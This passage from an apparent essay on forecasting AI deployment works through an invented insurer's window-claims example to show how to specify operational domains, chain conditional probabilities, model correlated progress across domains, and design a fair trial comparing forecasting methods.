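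*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) divides the specification of an AI agent into the knowledge and context it works from, the tools it acts with, and the process for verifying and approving its actions. A forecaster also has to specify how many mistakes are acceptable and how much work the system must do.

The insurer that wants AI to settle claims for broken windows could use six entries. The figures here are invented.

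| Entry | What the forecast specifies |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Claims of up to £1,000 for broken windows in British homes, in English, with at least two photographs |
| Tools | The customer database, a price list for glass and the payment system |
| Permitted actions | Pay the claim, ask for another photograph or pass the claim to a person, but never refuse it |
| Error tolerance | At most 5 wrong payments per 1,000, and at most 200 claims per 1,000 passed to a person |
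| Supervision | Nobody checks a payment before it goes out |
| Volume of use | At least 10,000 claims a month for three months in a row |

The forecast also needs a deadline and a judge, who could be the insurer's auditor. It limits how many claims the system can pass to a person because a system that passed on 999 of every 1,000 claims would make hardly any mistakes. Some entries may depend on each other. For example, the insurer might lower the £1,000 limit to £300 in the week after a storm, when false claims are harder to spot among the real ones.

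The error tolerance also affects how soon anybody can judge the forecast. Suppose the auditor checks 600 payments at random and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 5 per 1,000, the chance of that result would be

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the true rate is probably lower. But if the forecast allowed only 5 wrong payments per million, the auditor would have to check about 600,000 payments for the same confidence. At 10,000 claims a month, that would take five years.

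### One forecast in four steps

Sarma and colleagues distinguish forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of its deployment and of its effects on society. The insurer can link the capability and deployment forecasts in a chain of steps that must all happen by 31 December 2028. The probabilities in this chain are also invented.

| Step | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | Does an AI system meet the error limits on a sample of old claims? | 90% |
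| Validated, given capable | Does an independent auditor confirm this on new claims, while staff check every payment? | 80% |
| Permitted, given validated | Do the insurer's board and regulator allow payments that nobody checks? | 70% |
| Launched, given permitted | Does the system handle 10,000 claims a month for three months? | 60% |

The probability of the whole forecast is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 30%.

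Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the steps don't have to be independent. But a forecaster could easily enter an overall probability by mistake. Suppose an expert correctly estimates the overall chance of permission at 50% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). The expert has already allowed for the possibility that the system fails its audit, so a forecaster who put 50% in the third row would count that possibility twice and get a total of about 22%.

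If the board and regulator give permission in November 2028, the system can't complete three months of claims before the shared deadline. The last probability therefore has to allow for both early and late permission.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the insurer launches a capable system even if no independent auditor has confirmed its accuracy. That adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 5 points, and brings the total to 36%. The more steps a forecaster treats as necessary, the more such routes the chain may miss.

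The chain shows which news should change the forecast. If a much better model made the first step certain and left the other probabilities unchanged, the total would rise only from 30% to 34%, whereas permission from the board and regulator would raise it to 60%. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions partly because a bare probability doesn't help people decide what to do. The insurer, for example, would want to know how much an earlier audit would improve the chance of a launch.

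### Does splitting a forecast improve it?

Much of the evidence on splitting an estimate into parts comes from estimates of quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting made estimates more accurate for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, but less accurate for three of the four smaller ones. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and split estimates by a factor of 1.9. But for the number of Argentine immigrants, splitting increased the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate.

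In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum found a similar pattern in yearly figures such as airline revenues and cigarette production. Their splitting method cut forecast error by more than half for nine series that at least partly met its conditions, and made little difference for three that did not.

These results suggest that splitting may help an insurer estimate how many claims AI will handle, a large and unfamiliar number. They give less support to splitting the probability of a launch. MacGregor and Armstrong also warn that errors in the same direction compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. A cautious forecaster who reduced each of the insurer's four probabilities by a tenth would lower the combined probability by about a third, from 30% to 20%.

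In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) tested splitting a probability into separate estimates. They asked 96 people in Spain about three events, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability, then estimated how likely May was to win an election and how good her chances would have to be before she called one. The researchers combined the two estimates using four formulas, three of which beat the direct forecasts. The fourth did worse because it treated the event as certain if the estimated chances were good enough and impossible otherwise.

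Part of the improvement may have come from avoiding extreme probabilities. One of the three better formulas only produces probabilities between 27% and 73%, which protects a poor forecaster from very bad scores. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, ran a larger test with AI forecasters. Adding three to five smaller questions to each of 500 questions improved the average Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement appeared in 94.4% of the samples that the researchers redrew from their data, so it is probably real. The smaller questions also brought in extra research, done about two days later, which may explain some of the gain. The AI used the smaller forecasts as background and did not multiply them, so this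 is only indirect evidence for chains like the insurer's.

It is sensible to estimate the total directly as well. If the direct estimate is 60% and the chain gives 30%, the forecaster should look for a missing route or an overlooked obstacle before trusting either number.

### When many conditions must hold

A general threshold requires success in many domains at once. Suppose an AI system has to handle ten kinds of insurance claim, and each has a 90% chance of being ready by 2030. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them will be ready is

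0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If the domains are perfectly correlated, so that either all ten are ready or none is, the chance that all ten are ready is 90%. Two forecasters could therefore give the same probability for each domain and still differ by 55 percentage points on the general threshold.

Even a small shared risk makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common obstacle, such as a new law, blocks all ten domains, and that they are otherwise independent. If each domain still has an overall chance of 90%, the chance that all ten will be ready is

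0.95 × (0.9/0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 55%.

Correlation also affects the time between the first domain becoming ready and the last. Suppose each of the ten domains is equally likely to become ready at any time in the next ten years. If they are independent, the first will be ready after about 11 months on average, and the last after about nine years and one month. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten will be ready at the same time, after five years on average. A general threshold may therefore be reached soon after the first domains are ready, or long after.

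Using one company's model for all ten kinds of claim would link them in the same way that shared software links Waymo's cities.

### A model with both general and local progress

A forecaster can combine general progress with differences between domains in one formula:

log-odds of success in domain i at time t = aᵢ + bᵢ·g(t).

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Success means that AI completes a typical task in the domain to the stated standard. General capability at time t is g(t), which a forecaster could measure with something like Epoch's index. The number aᵢ is the log-odds of success in domain i when g is 0, so a harder domain has a lower aᵢ, and bᵢ is how much the log-odds rise when g rises by 1.

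Ho and colleagues use a version of this formula for benchmarks. Their slope α corresponds to bᵢ, and −αD corresponds to aᵢ.

In this invented example, g is 0 now and rises by 1 each year.

| | Window claims (a = 0, b = 1.5) | Injury claims (a = −2, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Success now | 50% | 12% |
| Success in two years | 95% | 27% |
| Success in four years | 99.8% | 50% |
| Wait until 95% success | About 2 years | About 10 years |

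In two years, the log-odds are 0 + 1.5 × 2 = 3 for window claims and −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1 for injury claims, which gives the 95% and 27% in the table. If g rose twice as fast, window claims would reach 95% success in about one year and injury claims in about five. General progress would bring both dates forward, but injury claims would still be about four years behind.

If every domain had the same a and b, a single general measure would be enough. If bᵢ were close to 0, general progress would be almost useless for forecasting that domain. The value of aᵢ can also change without any progress in AI. For example, if the insurer redesigned its claim form to get clearer photographs of windows, those claims would become easier.

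A new domain may have too few results for a reliable estimate of b. The forecaster can then borrow from domains with longer records, using a method that statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose b averages 1.0 across those domains and its true value varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.3. The new domain's few results suggest that b is 2.0, with a standard error of 0.6. Their weight should be

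0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2,

so the combined estimate is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.2. If further results reduced the standard error to 0.15, their weight would rise to 0.8.

Borrowing works well only if the new domain resembles the others. The longest records are mostly for work like programming and mathematics, so a forecaster who borrowed from them to predict progress in nursing might estimate b badly. The model also covers only the first step of the insurer's chain.

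### How the method can go wrong

Forecasters can choose domains that suit their opinions. In the 1990s, an optimist about driverless vehicles could have chosen airport terminals, and a sceptic could have chosen Boston in a snowstorm. Both would have been right without showing much skill. It would be better for somebody else to choose the domains, ideally at random from a list that already exists for another purpose, such as the insurer's categories of claim. Forecasters should also report how much of the work each domain covers, because window claims could be half of the insurer's work or 2% of it.

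The number of questions can also become unmanageable. *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (Shakeri, 2024) describes an operational domain as the set of all combinations of its conditions. Three kinds of road and two times of day give six combinations, and ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, a person with AI help took an average of 13 minutes to settle one question carefully. At that rate, 1,024 questions would take about 222 hours. AI agents could work faster, but the researchers estimated that theirs got about 5% of answers wrong. A forecaster can instead ask about a few combinations and use the model to estimate the rest.

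A forecaster who concentrates on narrow questions may also miss a general advance. Suppose they give each of 40 domains a 5% chance of success this year. The expected number of successes is two, whether or not the domains are correlated. If the domains are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one success and almost no chance of more than a handful. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of all 40. An employer would need very different plans for these two cases. Forecasters should therefore also forecast a general measure and give the chance that many domains succeed together.

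The combined model can miss sudden transfer between tasks. It assumes that g captures whatever progress the domains share, but a new technique, such as better mouse clicking, could improve many weak domains at once without raising g much. Suppose such a technique raised the log-odds for injury claims by 3. Success would jump from 12% to 73%. If there were a 10% chance of this happening tomorrow, the expected success rate would be

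0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 73% ≈ 18%.

But the actual rate would be either 12% or 73%, so the forecaster should report both possibilities as well as the average.

### A fair trial

To test whether naming the domain improves forecasts, researchers could recruit a few hundred forecasters and pair those with similar past Brier scores. They would toss a coin to decide which member of each pair forecasts by general autonomy level and which forecasts by operational domain. Both groups would get the same background reading and time.

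The level group would forecast when AI will reach certain tiers, such as Competent AGI, using the full definitions. For driving, it would use the SAE levels without an ODD, since a level with its ODD already names a domain. The domain group would forecast specific tasks and services, using entries like the insurer's. Everyone would then give probabilities for the same list of later events, which neither group had seen before. The researchers would compare scores only on these events, because the first sets of questions might differ in difficulty.

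At least half of the events should come from domains that the domain group has not just considered, since that group would otherwise have an unfair advantage. Researchers should draw the events at random from a list fixed in advance, with deadlines from six months to three years away. They should also avoid including too many events based on announced plans. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. A list full of such questions would favour whichever group was more pessimistic.

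Even if the events were independent, the trial would need more than 300 of them to detect a difference as small as the earlier one between forecasters who answer 70% and 60%. Suppose instead that the events came in clusters of ten, such as launches by one company, and the differences between the groups' scores had a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster. The researchers would then need about

300 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 840

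events to get as much information as from 300 independent ones. Recruiting more forecasters would not solve the problem, because they would all be forecasting the same outcomes. Some questions would also turn out to be impossible to settle. Bosse and colleagues put the share at about 4% for their own questions and 8% for Metaculus, so the researchers should write slightly more than 900.

Two more groups would make the trial more informative. One would forecast a general capability index before seeing the events, to test the view that a single measure is enough. The other would forecast the events without any preparation, to show whether preparing helped. If the domain group did best only in the domains it had already considered, the benefit would probably come from studying those domains. If it also did best in other domains, specifying conditions might be useful in itself.

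Researchers could use the first sets of questions to test clarity separately. Several judges would independently settle each question after its deadline, and the researchers would count how often the judges disagreed on the level questions and on the domain questions.
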